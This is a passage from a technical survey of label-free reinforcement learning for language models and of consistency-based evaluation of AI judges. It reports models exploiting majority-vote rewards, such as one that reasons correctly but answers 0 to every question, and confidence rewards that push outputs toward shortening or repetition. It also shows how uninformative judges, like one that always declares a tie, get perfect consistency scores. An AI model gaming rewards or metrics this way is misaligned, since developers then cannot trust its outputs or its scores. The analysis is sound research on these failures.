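A penalty for moving away from the original model, rather than the latest one, would stop the process early. With β = 1, the 60% answer would reach 80% and stay there. Developers usually choose a much smaller β, however. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used 0.001, which in this calculation puts the limit too close to 100% to measure the difference.

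The outcome is better if the model starts out better. If it gives the right answer 60% of the time on three quarters of the questions and 40% of the time on the rest, training raises its accuracy from 55% to 75%. The model learns to give in one attempt the answer it previously needed a vote to find. Its single answers are then as accurate as its votes, so training on the votes can't improve it further.

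He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, using a related reward for confident output. The model's most probable answer changed from wrong to right or from right to wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training just made the model more confident in its original answer.

### The same answer to every question

In the limit of the two-answer example, the model gives one fixed answer per question, but its answers still differ between questions, and half of them are right. Its outputs therefore still carry information, unlike those of a collapsed model, which gives the same answer to every question.

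Both models receive the full reward. The vote only compares solutions to the same question. In the graph of paired inputs, the samples for one question form a connected component, and the reward does not require different components to have different values. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit majority voting by answering 0 to every mathematics problem.

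Rahman and colleagues saw this happen. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model with three billion parameters, on science questions with majority-vote reward. Performance improved for a while, then broke down after 500 steps as the model converged on a single output. They print two of its solutions from step 846:

| Question | Result reached in the reasoning | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
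| How much sucrose gives a certain concentration in 100 g of water? | 68.4 g | 0 | 1 |
| What is the top speed of a wheel driven by torque τ₀ against friction kω? | τ₀/k | 0 | 1 |

In both cases the model's reasoning is correct, but it then writes 0 as the final answer. The model could still solve these problems, but because the reward depended only on the final answer, training had made that answer stop depending on the reasoning.

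The calculation for separate questions does not explain how a model gets from the first outcome to the second. A likely explanation is that all questions share the same parameters. On a hard question, sampled answers may be so scattered that if the model answers 0 in 15% of its solutions, and no other answer has more than 10% of the votes, 0 wins. This can happen on hundreds of hard questions, and each time the update makes the model more likely to answer 0 on every question. Votes on other questions do not strengthen the correct answer to a hard question in this way. Once the model answers 0 to everything, the votes are unanimous and the updates stop, so the reward cannot move the model away from 0.

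### When accuracy falls

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority-vote reward did at least as well as training with the correct answers on three sets of competition problems. With further training, the reward kept rising while accuracy on those problems fell. They varied the sampling temperature, the size of the updates, the number of samples and the weight of the penalty for moving away from the original model, and saw the same pattern in nearly every setting. With the most stable combination, the breakdown came after around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

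The timing varied widely between models. He et al. measured it by reward accuracy, the share of rewards that match what the correct answer would have produced.

| Model | Training questions | Result of majority-vote reward |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base, most stable settings | DAPO-17k | Broke down around step 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | DAPO-17k | Reward accuracy near zero by step 200 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | DAPO-17k | Reward accuracy stayed above 80% |
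| Llama-3.1-8B | DAPO-17k | Broke down by step 40 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1,024 science questions | Improved, then broke down after step 500 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 1,024 mathematics questions | Stayed stable |

The last two rows come from Rahman and colleagues, who found lasting improvement only in the model with extra mathematical pretraining. The problem does not depend on one group's code. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports a sharp decline in voting accuracy for three models trained on the MATH data set: Qwen3-8B-Base and two from the table, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

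He and colleagues call all these failures model collapse, whatever the model ends up answering. They attribute them to the sharpening in their theorem, but the theorem does not predict such a large drop in reward accuracy. If every question kept its initial majority answer, the number of questions with a correct label would never change, so reward accuracy could not fall below the share of questions on which that answer was right. A drop to near zero means either that almost all of the initial majorities were wrong or that the model has stopped favouring the right ones. Early in training, the model did about as well as one trained with correct answers, which is evidence against the first explanation. The theorem's first condition, that the winning answer never changes, therefore probably fails before or during the collapse.

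He et al. propose choosing which models to train further by the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% under majority-vote reward. Of the seven models they compared, those that lasted longer also gained more from training with correct answers. The seven lasted between 14 and 195 steps, with settings chosen to speed up the failure. The test requires correct answers, because reward accuracy as they define it compares the vote's rewards with correct ones, though they describe the test as needing no labels.

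Rewarding a model for confidence rather than agreement leads to other degenerate solutions. Multiplying the probabilities of all the words in a solution favours short solutions, because every extra word lowers the product. Averaging the model's uncertainty per word removes this incentive, but the model can then lower the average by repeating predictable text. He and colleagues observed both shortening and repetition. In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, a third measure of confidence led to a breakdown in every setting, including on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B.

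### Why wrong votes can help

Despite these failures, majority-vote reward often improves a model that trains for a limited time. *Dual Consensus* (Du, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports the following averages over eight benchmarks after two passes through about 14,000 mathematics problems. The last column shows the paper's own method.

| Model | Untrained (%) | Majority vote (%) | Correct answers (%) | Dual consensus (%) |
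|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.3 | 27.8 | 31.5 | 31.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 40.0 | 46.4 | 47.8 | 47.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 44.9 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 50.9 |

On the two Qwen models, rewarding agreement with the majority vote produced most of the improvement that rewarding correct answers did. Sharpening explains only part of this gain. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier result in which training with majority votes raised the accuracy of the vote, measured over 64 samples, from 66.4% to 85.2%. If training only strengthened each question's existing majority answer, the vote could not have become more accurate.

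Wilson and colleagues explain such results by looking at the whole batch of questions behind each update. The model uses the same parameters for every question, so its solutions to one question change mostly because of the others. They found that a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on it. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong for 76 questions, but the combined update still raised the expected correctness of the model's solutions on 82% of them.

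What matters is whether the errors add up. A hundred steps of equal length in unrelated directions take a walker about ten steps from the start, while a hundred steps in one direction take the walker a hundred. Wilson and colleagues compare the majority-vote update with the one that correct answers would give. Let R be the length of the part at right angles to the correct update, divided by the length of the correct update. If wrong labels change a question's contribution by about as much as the contribution itself, their result becomes:

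R² = ε · [1 + (εB − 1)ρₑ] / [1 + (B − 1)ρ_g]

Here B is the number of questions in the batch and ε the share with wrong labels. The alignment ρₑ measures how far the errors on different questions point the same way, and ρ_g does the same for the correct contributions. With ε = 0.4 and ρ_g = 0.02, which is close to a value they measured, R is:

| Questions in the batch | Unrelated errors (ρₑ = 0) | Equally aligned errors (ρₑ = 0.02) |
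|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.26 | 0.45 |
| 25,600 | 0.03 | 0.40 |

A larger batch almost removes unrelated errors, even though 40% of the labels are wrong. Aligned errors remain however large the batch is.

Wilson and colleagues measured the alignment on real updates. In Qwen3-4B-Base before training, the majority vote's errors were 30 to 60 times less aligned than the correct contributions, about the same as for random rewards. In five models from two families, they found no detectable difference in direction between the expected majority-vote update and the expected correct one.

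They also reversed 20% of the correct rewards at random, which did not change the direction of the expected update. When they reversed the same share but picked the longest correct and shortest incorrect solutions, the cosine between the resulting update and the correct one fell to 0.29, where 1 would mean the same direction. When they reversed 31% this way, the cosine was −0.13, so the model would have moved slightly away from the correct direction.

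These findings held up during a short training run. Of 66 difficult problems on which the untrained model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. None of the 66 was chosen for training. On a set of 500 problems, rewarding agreement with the majority answer raised voting accuracy over 64 samples from 74.7% to 77.2%, while rewarding correct answers raised it to 84.5%.

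Part of the benefit may have little to do with the votes. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that Qwen models can improve even when the rewards are unrelated to correctness. He and colleagues cite a study that attributes early gains to learning the required answer format. They also trained a model on 32 problems for which almost every majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels matched the correct answers, yet the model's scores on two sets of competition problems had risen. Wrong labels can evidently teach something useful, so an early rise in accuracy is weak evidence that the votes are mostly right.

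### Whether the explanation fits the breakdowns

Wilson and colleagues' explanation requires errors that are specific to individual questions, a large and varied batch, and labels from the current model. Always answering 0 violates the first requirement, because the error is the same on every question. The explanation is therefore compatible with the collapse, since unrelated errors cancel early in training and a shared error that does not cancel appears later.

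There is no direct evidence yet of the change from one to the other. Wilson and colleagues report results only up to step 20, but most of the breakdowns in the table came between steps 200 and 1,000. They mention a sharp rise in the randomness of the model's output after step 15 but do not analyse it. Between steps 3 and 11, the total error grew roughly as the number of steps to the power 0.59, slightly faster than a random walk, while the total of the correct updates grew with a power of 0.76. If these rates continued, the errors would matter less and less as training went on, so for accuracy to break down, the errors have to become more alike at some later point.

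Wilson and colleagues expect problems when a model sees the same questions repeatedly, because the same errors accumulate. A study by He and colleagues found the reverse. They trained for 600 steps with 32 questions per step and varied the number of different questions. Training remained stable with 32 or 128 different questions, although each of the 32 appeared 600 times. Accuracy broke down with 512 or more, even when there were 16,384 questions and the model saw most of them only once.

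He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set leads to narrow memorisation, which leaves the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged. By a standard measure of the difference between outputs, the model trained on 32 questions had moved about half as far from the original after 600 steps as the model trained on 512. There may also be a simpler reason. The votes on the 32 questions soon became almost unanimous, and a unanimous vote produces no update, so training on a small set may be safe largely because it soon stops changing the model. This suits a developer who wants to adapt a model to one test, as He and colleagues did successfully with 40 competition problems, but it gives no way to keep improving a model on more and more questions.

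### Proposed safeguards

Du and colleagues' dual consensus tries to identify wrong majorities by disturbing the model:

1. The model samples solutions as usual.
2. A temporary copy takes one training step that lowers the probability of the words it was most confident about.
3. The copy samples the same number of solutions.
4. The label is the answer with the highest harmonic mean, 2p₀p₁/(p₀ + p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are its shares of the two sets of samples.
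5. Solutions that match the label get a reward of 1, and those that match only the original majority get 0.5.

The method relies on correct answers surviving the disturbance better than popular mistakes. Suppose a wrong answer drops from 60% to 10% of the samples while the right one drops from 40% to 30%. Their scores are 0.17 and 0.34, so the right answer becomes the label. If the wrong answer drops only to 40%, it scores 0.48 and becomes the label instead. A misconception that the model reaches by many different routes could well be as robust as the correct answer.

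Dual consensus beat the ordinary vote by 3.6 points on the Llama model, 1.0 on the smaller Qwen model and 0.7 on the larger one. Training lasted only two passes through the data, too few to show whether dual consensus prevents the breakdown that He and colleagues saw after about four. The method cannot bring back an answer that has disappeared from the ordinary samples. If all of those samples end in 0, every other answer has a p₀ of zero and therefore a score of zero, so the label is 0 as long as the copy gives that answer at least once.

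*Co-rewarding* uses votes across rephrased versions of a question. This kept voting accuracy stable on the three Qwen models where it fell sharply under the ordinary vote. The method depends on rephrasing not changing the correct answer, but Du and colleagues warn that it often does. The method should help against mistakes that depend on wording, but not against a model that answers 0 to every question, because that model also answers 0 to every rephrased version.

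Zhang and colleagues reward the path to the answer as well as the answer itself. Their method, CoVo, stops at intermediate points in each solution and measures which of the sampled final answers is then most probable under the model. A solution gets a high reward if its own final answer is already the most probable at most of these points, and if the last point where another answer is most probable comes early. This should lower the reward for a solution that works towards 68.4 g and then ends in 0, provided that another sample ended in 68.4 g. If all the samples end in 0, there is no other answer to compare with, so 0 is the most probable at every point by default. CoVo adds a bonus for less predictable text to keep the samples varied, so its protection against collapse depends on this bonus working early enough.

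None of these three comparisons would detect a model that has already collapsed, because they all stay within one question and its variants. A developer could instead compare answers across questions, either by counting how often the same answer wins on unrelated problems or by adding a penalty for this. Both methods assume that correct answers vary, which is reasonable for calculations but less so for yes-or-no questions.

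Another approach is to replace agreement with a check that is easier than the task. A study by He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle that requires combining given numbers to reach a target. The model proposed a solution, then judged in a separate prompt whether it was correct. Reward accuracy fell at first, as the model began to exploit its own judgements, then recovered and stayed above 50%, and the model kept improving. The method depends on the model's ability to check solutions. The small base model succeeded with only one of two wordings of the checking prompt, while a version trained to follow instructions succeeded with both. In a survey of such methods, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the less a reward depends on independent evidence, the more vulnerable it is to correlated errors.

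Rahman and colleagues found that majority-vote reward did not improve their Llama models, whose reasoning on mathematics often did not support their final answers, even correct ones. The researchers then trained a Llama base model on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text, followed by 43,500 problems with written-out reasoning. After this training, majority-vote reward improved the model's performance on new problems. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not lead to this improvement. Rahman and colleagues had filtered the collection of reasoning examples for correct final answers, so this remedy uses labels too, but at an earlier stage.

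## Scoring AI judges by their consistency and which uninformative judges pass

Majority-vote reward uses a model's agreement with itself in place of an answer key. Researchers also use self-agreement to evaluate AI judges. The usual test compares a judge's verdicts with human ones, but human labels are expensive, and people often disagree about which of two good answers is better. Measuring consistency requires only the judge and some answers to evaluate.

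### What a contradiction proves

In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) explain how to detect a model's errors when nobody knows the right output. In each check, if the inputs meet one condition, the correct outputs must meet another, so a model whose outputs don't meet it has made at least one error. For example, a team cannot win the football World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a forecaster that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning and a 40% chance of surviving the group stage must have made a mistake, although we can't tell which forecast is wrong.

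This reasoning gives a lower bound on an AI judge's error rate. If a judge prefers answer A in one order and answer B in the other, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong. A judge that fails the swap test on 30% of pairs is therefore wrong in at least 15% of its verdicts.

Fluri and colleagues warn that a model can show no consistency violations and still have flaws. In one experiment, they asked GPT-3.5-turbo to decide whether 1,560 suspects should get bail, then made each suspect's criminal record better or worse. In 78 cases the model refused bail at first but granted it when the record was worse. They suggest that contradictions were this rare because the data had few features, which made it easy to apply simple, mostly consistent rules. They add that such decisions need not be legally correct. A model that refused bail to everyone would have produced no contradictions.

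An inconsistent model can also be very capable. Leela Chess Zero plays chess far better than any human. Rotating or mirroring a board without pawns cannot change who is winning, but it shifted Leela's evaluation by more than 0.1, on a scale from −1 to 1, in 6.1% of positions. Eight times as much search reduced the number of these failures by a factor of 3 to 6.6 but did not eliminate them.

Counting contradictions can therefore rank a worse judge above a better one. Suppose one answer in every pair is better, and a judge picks it 80% of the time, independently in each order. This judge fails the swap test on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of pairs. A second judge always picks the longer answer, which is better in 60% of pairs. It never fails the swap test but makes twice as many errors.

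### The checks in use

Researchers apply five main checks to judges:

- **Repeat:** the judge should give the same verdict when it sees an unchanged input again. This measures test-retest reliability.
- **Swap:** it should prefer the same answer in both orders.
- **Paraphrase:** its verdict should survive a rewording that preserves the meaning of the question and the answers.
- **Transitivity:** if A beats B and B beats C, A should beat C. If A ties with B and B ties with C, A should tie with C.
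- **Score against comparison:** the answer with the higher grade should also win a direct comparison.

Random variation in a judge's output can make it fail any of these checks, so the repeat check helps interpret the others. Fluri and colleagues asked language models for the same forecast four times and found that randomness explained less than 20% of the large disagreements between paraphrases.

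### How SAGE scores a judge

The test suite SAGE, introduced in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, combines the swap and transitivity checks. It contains 650 questions, some from the benchmark RewardBench2 and some from real conversations with chatbots. SAGE has two versions, each with six answers per question. In SAGE-Easy, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In SAGE-Hard, they all come from Gemini-2.5-Flash, so they are closer in quality.

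The judge compares every pair of answers in both orders, which gives 15 pairs and 30 verdicts per question. Let y_ij be the verdict when answer i comes first and answer j second, again written as +1 for the first answer, −1 for the second and 0 for a tie. The two metrics are:

intra-pair instability = (number of pairs with y_ij ≠ −y_ji) / 15

order violations = minimum over all rankings of (number of verdicts with y_ij ≠ p_ij)

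Here p_ij is the verdict that a ranking of the six answers implies, and rankings may contain ties. Instability is the share of pairs that fail the swap test. The number of order violations is the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change for all 30 to fit one ranking. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and does so in both orders, its instability on these three answers is zero. But to fit a ranking, one of the three preferences has to be reversed in both orders, so there are two order violations.

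A SAGE score is the average over all 650 questions, and lower is better. The table shows six of the thirteen general-purpose models in the main experiment, along with human annotators who judged a sample of 50 questions.

| Judge | Instability, Easy | Instability, Hard | Order violations, Easy | Order violations, Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 0.072 | 0.250 | 1.09 | 4.08 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.126 | 0.388 | 1.92 | 6.08 |
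| GPT-5-Chat | 0.143 | 0.436 | 2.16 | 6.70 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.164 | 0.502 | 2.50 | 7.87 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.221 | 0.573 | 3.41 | 8.87 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.279 | 0.464 | 4.43 | 7.69 |
| Human annotators | 0.145 | 0.332 | 2.24 | 6.52 |

Even Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most consistent model, failed the swap test on a quarter of the hard pairs. Some of these failures may matter little. If two answers are almost equally good, a judge that changes its choice when they are swapped is wrong, but neither verdict is far from the truth.

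The two metrics overlap because most order violations come from swap failures. No ranking can agree with both verdicts on a pair that fails the swap test, so each such pair adds at least one order violation. For Gemini-2.5-Pro on SAGE-Hard, swap failures account for at least 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of the 4.08 violations, and the share is at least 89% for all thirteen models. Cycles such as the one above therefore contribute little.

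The human scores are not directly comparable with the models' scores. Twenty graduate students took part, and different students judged the two orders of each pair. Two students with stable but different preferences would therefore count as inconsistent, whereas each model was compared only with itself. The scores show that people disagree about similar answers, but they are weak evidence for the SAGE paper's claim that individual annotators struggle to keep their preferences consistent.

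SAGE also shows how much a judge's set-up affects its consistency. When a model wrote down criteria once per question and used them for all comparisons on that question, its instability fell by 16.1%. Panels of three models were usually slightly more consistent than their best member. Debates between copies of one model usually increased instability, and on the easy questions they raised Qwen3-4B's from 0.129 to 0.334.

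Different consistency checks can favour different judges. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* compared judges' grades with their direct comparisons on SAGE-Hard. The two agreed in 40% of cases for Llama-3.1-8B, the least stable of the thirteen models, and in 33% for Gemini-2.5-Pro, the most stable.

### Uninformative judges with perfect scores

The table applies SAGE's formulas to imaginary judges, assuming that the six answers to a question all differ in quality and length. Its last column, which is not part of SAGE, gives the share of correct verdicts.

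| Judge | Repeat failures | Paraphrase failures | Instability | Order violations | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer wins | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Always "tie" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Longer answer wins | 0% if rewording keeps the order of lengths | same | 0 | 0 | share of pairs where the longer answer is better |
| Worse answer wins | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Always the first answer | 0% | 0% | 1 | 15 | 50% |
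| Coin toss between the two answers | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 8 to 9 | 50% |

A judge that picks answers by length alone always gives the same verdict on the same input. Rewording the answers reverses its verdict only if it changes which one is longer.

The judge that always declares a tie passes the swap test, and it has no order violations because a ranking in which all six answers tie fits all 30 verdicts. A real model could behave this way, since SAGE's prompt offers a tie as one of three verdicts. The judge that prefers worse answers also gets perfect scores because it follows a ranking, even though that ranking is reversed. The two judges with poor scores, by contrast, are right half the time.

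Six answers can be ranked in 4,683 ways, counting ties. A judge that follows any of these rankings has no instability and no order violations, but only one ranking is correct. Similarly, Farquhar and colleagues showed that every yes-or-no feature reaches the lowest possible loss in contrast-consistent search. A judge can pass the swap and transitivity checks by giving each answer a fixed number and comparing the numbers, whether they measure quality, length or anything else. If it also reports these numbers as grades, it passes the check that its grades match its comparisons.

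A judge does not have to declare a tie every time to benefit. Suppose that it declares a tie with probability t and otherwise tosses a coin, independently in each order. Its instability is:

1 − t² − (1 − t)²/2

If a judge picks its verdicts at random and favours neither answer, the chance that two of its verdicts on the same pair differ is 0.5 when it never declares a tie, 0.67 when it declares one a third of the time, and 0.185 when it does so 90% of the time. The 0.185 is lower, and so better, than Gemini-2.5-Pro's 0.250 on SAGE-Hard, although this judge has no information about the answers.

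*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* argues that order violations give a lower bound on the number of errors. This is correct as long as the true verdicts fit a ranking, and it implies that Gemini-2.5-Pro got at least 14% of its verdicts wrong on SAGE-Hard. But for the judge that always declares a tie, the bound is zero even though all 30 of its verdicts are wrong.

Real training data can push a judge towards such a rule. In the data used to train the JudgeLRM judges, the SAGE paper finds a question for which the correct answer, "no", received a score of 2, while a rambling list of mostly unrelated questions received 4. On SAGE-Hard, the smaller JudgeLRM model was less stable than the model it was built on, but the larger one was more stable, with instability falling from 0.815 to 0.643. We can't tell from this improvement alone whether the larger model got better at recognising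 quality or learned to prefer longer answers.

### Why consistency can still predict accuracy

Among the thirteen models, consistency was a good guide to accuracy. SAGE's metrics had rank correlations of about 0.79 to 0.80 with the models' error rates on a deliberately difficult part of LLMBar, a benchmark with human labels. The correlations were 0.88 to 0.89 with error rates on 599 labelled questions from RewardBench2.

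These results are compatible with the perfect scores of uninformative judges. The thirteen models were general-purpose systems that differed widely in ability, and nobody had selected them for low SAGE scores. A more capable model usually makes fewer random errors and depends less on the order of the answers, so it is both more consistent and more accurate. The correlation across these models does not predict what happens when a developer changes a judge specifically to make it more consistent, because declaring more ties would also improve the score.

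Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether language models' forecasts met ten logical conditions. They compared the violations with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the forecast probabilities and the outcomes (1 or 0). The correlation for all ten checks combined was between 0.49 and 0.85, depending on the questions and on how they measured violations. They left out forecasters that did worse than always answering 50%, because including them would have favoured their own hypothesis.

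Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who always answers 50% passes three of their checks, but by their formulas such a forecaster passes seven of the ten. The table shows four of the conditions, where F is the forecast probability. The last column gives the range of correlations between violations and the Brier score.

| Condition | Always 0% | Always 50% | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
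| F(P) + F(not P) = 1 | Fails | Passes | −0.36 to 0.67 |
| F(P) = F(paraphrase of P) | Passes | Passes | 0.13 to 0.61 |
| F(P) × F(Q if P) = F(P and Q) | Passes | Fails | 0.69 to 0.92 |
| F(P or Q) = F(P) + F(Q but not P) | Passes | Fails | 0.20 to 0.77 |

Some combinations of conditions rule out every constant forecast without using labels. If F always equals c, the first condition requires c = 0.5 and the third requires c² = c, which means c is 0 or 1, so no constant satisfies both. The third condition also had the highest correlations of the ten, perhaps because it is harder to satisfy without keeping track of how events are related.

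Forecasts can satisfy all ten conditions and still be inaccurate. A forecaster could imagine a single future in detail and assign 100% to everything that happens in it and 0% to everything else. These forecasts would satisfy every condition, however much the imagined future differed from the real one.

Paleka and colleagues also tried to improve a forecaster by making it more consistent. Their method generates related questions, asks the model for a forecast on each, and adjusts the forecasts until they satisfy the chosen condition. For example, it would move forecasts of 50% and 60% for two paraphrases of the same question to about 55%. The method made GPT-4o-mini more consistent on the targeted conditions, but did not reliably improve its accuracy or its consistency on other conditions. They conclude that a model could learn to score well on consistency without becoming a better forecaster.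 They tested only a few versions of the method, so their results do not rule out gains from a broader set of checks.

In an earlier experiment, Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each question and answer both together. The share of large violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9% for opposite questions but rose from 12.5% to 17.3% for paraphrases. They call this only a small piece of evidence, but it is a reason not to treat success on one check as a sign of general consistency.

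### Consistently choosing the same model

Ramaswamy, Demeure and Rrapaj (2025), in *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores*, define consistency differently. They ask whether a judge keeps choosing the same model's answers over a series of different questions. If p is the share of contests that one of two models wins, with a tie counting as half a win, then:

consistency score = 1 − 4 × average of p(1 − p)

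The average weights each pair of models by its number of contests. The score is 1 if one model in each pair wins all of that pair's contests, and 0 if every pair splits its contests evenly.

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied this to 24 judges, using 2,800 contests between 140 pairs of models. They compared each judge's consistency score with its own Elo rating, which measures how often people prefer its answers to those of other models. The correlation was 0.91, and ratings predicted from the consistency score were off by 35 points on average, with actual ratings ranging from 1008 to 1315. This is evidence about how well a model answers questions, which is related to but different from how well it judges answers.

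This score treats uninformative judges very differently than SAGE does. The table applies the formula to one pair of models, with 20 contests split equally between the two orders.

| Judge | Share won by the favoured model | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Always "tie" | 50% | 0 |
| Always the first answer | 50% | 0 |
| Coin toss | about 50% | 0.05 |
| Better answer wins, where one model is better in 70% of contests | 70% | 0.16 |
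| Longer answer wins, where one model writes more in 90% of contests | 90% | 0.64 |
| Always prefers one model's style | 100% | 1 |

The formula excludes constant verdicts because it works partly as a spread term, which scores a judge higher for separating the models. But it also penalises a perfect judge when each model sometimes gives the better answer. A judge that responds to length or a recognisable style can score much higher than the perfect judge, even if it favours the weaker model.

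The problem is smaller when one model is much stronger than the other, since a good judge will then choose the same model almost every time. Ramaswamy and colleagues reached a correlation of 0.88 using only the ten pairs of models whose Elo ratings differed most. Picking these pairs requires ratings based on human votes, although computing the score does not.

The score was also less useful for choosing among good models. Ramaswamy and colleagues divided the judges into three groups by performance. The score's correlations with Elo ratings were 0.74 and 0.76 within the lower two groups, but only 0.12 within the top group. The groups were small, so these figures are imprecise, but much of the overall correlation evidently came from large differences in ability between the groups.

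### Removing contradictions with finer verdicts

Some contradictions arise because the grade a judge reports discards information in its output probabilities. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) recovers this information without further training. Suppose a judge gives one answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 5, and another answer a 60% probability of a 4 and a 40% probability of a 3. If the judge reports the most probable grade, both answers get a 4. The expected grades, 4.4 and 3.6, preserve the difference. TrustJudge uses expected grades on a 100-point scale.

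To compare two answers, the usual procedure asks the judge for a verdict in each order and records a tie if the verdicts disagree. This can hide position bias, because a judge that always picks the first answer is recorded as always declaring a tie, which produces no transitivity violations. TrustJudge instead adds up each outcome's probabilities from the two orders. If these are 0.5 and 0.3 for answer A, 0.3 and 0.6 for answer B, and 0.2 and 0.1 for a tie, the totals are 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so B wins. The usual procedure would record a tie, because the judge favours A in the first order and B in the second.

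Wang and colleagues tested the method on answers to 580 questions, with grades and preferences that people had verified. The table gives percentages before and after applying the method. A conflict occurs when a grade and a comparison disagree, including when two answers have equal grades but one wins the comparison. Transitivity violations are the share of five-answer sets that contain a contradiction.

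| Judge | Grade conflicts | Transitivity violations | Verdicts matching the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7 → 29.2 | 54.7 → 17.8 | 72.1 → 78.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 29.7 → 23.8 | 37.0 → 8.5 | 75.7 → 81.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 23.3 → 14.9 | 15.2 → 4.4 | 80.4 → 81.6 |
| GPT-4o | 28.0 → 22.6 | 24.3 → 6.0 | 78.7 → 81.5 |

Reporting accuracy alongside consistency shows whether the judges became more accurate or only more consistent. All four judges became more accurate, but their errors fell by only 6% to 25%, while their transitivity violations fell by 68% to 77%.

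Even this gain in accuracy may not reflect better judgement. When the label names a winner, a tie is always wrong but a random pick is right half the time, so replacing ties with winners can raise accuracy without any new information about quality. The evidence from grades is also mixed. Wang and colleagues compared TrustJudge's grades and ordinary ones with verified grades, and TrustJudge's were closer between 45% and 57% of the time.

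With TrustJudge, GPT-4o still disagreed with the labels on 18.5% of comparisons. A set of five answers involves ten comparisons, so at this rate it would contain almost two wrong verdicts on average. Yet only 6% of the sets contained a contradiction, so most of the wrong verdicts were consistent with the other verdicts, and counting contradictions would miss them.

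## Training AI judges to give the same verdict on paired inputs

Training a judge to be consistent can teach it a stable but irrelevant rule, such as always picking the longer answer. Whether this happens depends largely on how the reward combines consistency with correct labels.

### Four possible rewards

Suppose each pair contains one better answer, a label identifies it, and the judge sees the pair in both orders. A developer could reward correctness, consistency, the sum of the two, or only verdicts that are correct in both orders. The table shows the average reward per pair that three judges would receive, with the correctness reward averaged over the two orders.

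| Judge | Correct | Consistent | Sum | Correct in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 70% of the time, independently in each order | 0.70 | 0.58 | 1.28 | 0.49 |
| Longer answer wins, which is right on 60% of pairs | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.60 | 0.60 |
| Always "tie" | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

The noisy judge is consistent when it is right in both orders or wrong in both, which happens on 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 of the pairs. It is right in both orders on 0.7² = 0.49 of the pairs.

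If the reward requires correctness in both orders, the judge that always declares a tie receives no reward. But the length rule still scores higher than the noisy judge, even though the length rule makes more mistakes. A judge with independent errors would need an accuracy of more than 77% to score higher than the length rule under this reward, and more than 85% under the sum. Only the plain correctness reward ranks the three judges by accuracy.

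These figures hold only if being right in one order is independent of being right in the other. If the correlation between the two is ρ, the noisy judge is right in both orders on 0.49 + 0.21ρ of the pairs, so it overtakes the length rule once ρ exceeds 0.52. Some correlation is likely, since some pairs are easier than others. For example, a judge that is always right on 40% of pairs and guesses at random each time on the rest also has an accuracy of 70%, but it is right in both orders on 55% of pairs.

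The table also treats the judges as fixed, but training can change them. A judge that is always right would earn the maximum under all four rewards. If the noisy judge has a 70% chance of being right on every pair, it can reach that maximum by always giving its more likely verdict. The length rule has an advantage only if training cannot remove the noise, as with the reading error in the linear grader.

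### Rewarding verdicts that are right in both orders

Most developers who train judges by reinforcement learning reward only the correctness of the final verdict, which Hong, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation*, call the dominant approach. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, compared this with the reward in the table's last column:

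reward = 1 if the verdicts on (A, B) and (B, A) are both correct, otherwise 0

The labels for the 22,000 training pairs come from how the pairs were built, so no human had to compare the answers. For 17,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and this answer is labelled as the worse one. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse answer reaches the wrong result. However, a judge could recognise many of the worse chat answers just by noticing that they respond to a different instruction, which is a narrower skill than judging quality.

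The table shows results in percent for a judge based on Llama-3.1-8B. The test, PPE Correctness, contains about 12,700 pairs of answers to questions with checkable solutions. The last column, derived from the others, gives the share of pairs on which the judge was right in neither order.

| Training | Accuracy in each order | Right in both | Right in neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 and 54.1 | 30.2 | 21.4 |
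| Correctness reward, one random order per pair | 58.3 and 57.6 | 38.3 | 22.4 |
| Correctness reward, both orders | 59.2 and 58.4 | 39.1 | 21.5 |
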